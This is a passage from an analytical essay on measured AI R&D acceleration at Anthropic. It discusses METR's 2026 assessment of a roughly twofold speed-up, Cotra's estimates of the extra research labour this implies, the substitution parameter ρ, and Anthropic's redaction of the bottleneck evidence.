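The best evidence about actual acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concludes that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised METR, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

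Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main public measurement, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Anthropic's acceleration may look larger because its earlier progress was comparatively slow, and the company may also have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks.

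METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed.

The speed-up formula gives a twofold acceleration for a multiplier of 2.3, but the match with METR's result is probably a coincidence. The formula calculates how quickly a company could finish the same models on the same chips, while METR measured how fast capabilities improved at a company whose compute was growing fourfold a year. The timing doesn't fit either. TasteVal's multipliers have been doubling every three months, so the best model would have scored only about 0.6 six months before Opus 5.5. AI systems were therefore less efficient with experiments than the best experts for much of the year METR studied. They must have helped in other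 ways too, probably by writing code faster and keeping more chips busy.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what the twofold figure implies about research itself. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its recipe. If both normally contribute equally to progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, recipes have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

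Cotra estimates how much extra labour a two- to threefold acceleration would take. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that ρ is 0, so the labour needed is the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff included estimates as high as 12, though METR gave these little weight because the staff hadn't thought about them for long.

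Cotra's answer depends on ρ. For recipes to improve three times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, labour would have to rise 9-fold if ρ is 0, 12-fold if it is −0.2 and 22-fold if it is −0.4. An independent measurement of the increase in labour could therefore be used to estimate ρ, but current estimates are too vague to tell these values apart. A ρ of −1, near the bottom of the economists' range, is hard to reconcile with a threefold speedup because it would limit the speedup to twofold.

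Most of the other limits are still far from being reached. Anthropic's overall acceleration is below even the lowest limit in the first table, 3.1, so it can't show which limit is right. A slowdown as a company neared its limit would be better evidence, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It also found that AI systems had yet to do major model-training tasks on their own, so AI could still take on more of the work.

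Outsiders cannot easily judge how far to rely on that finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.
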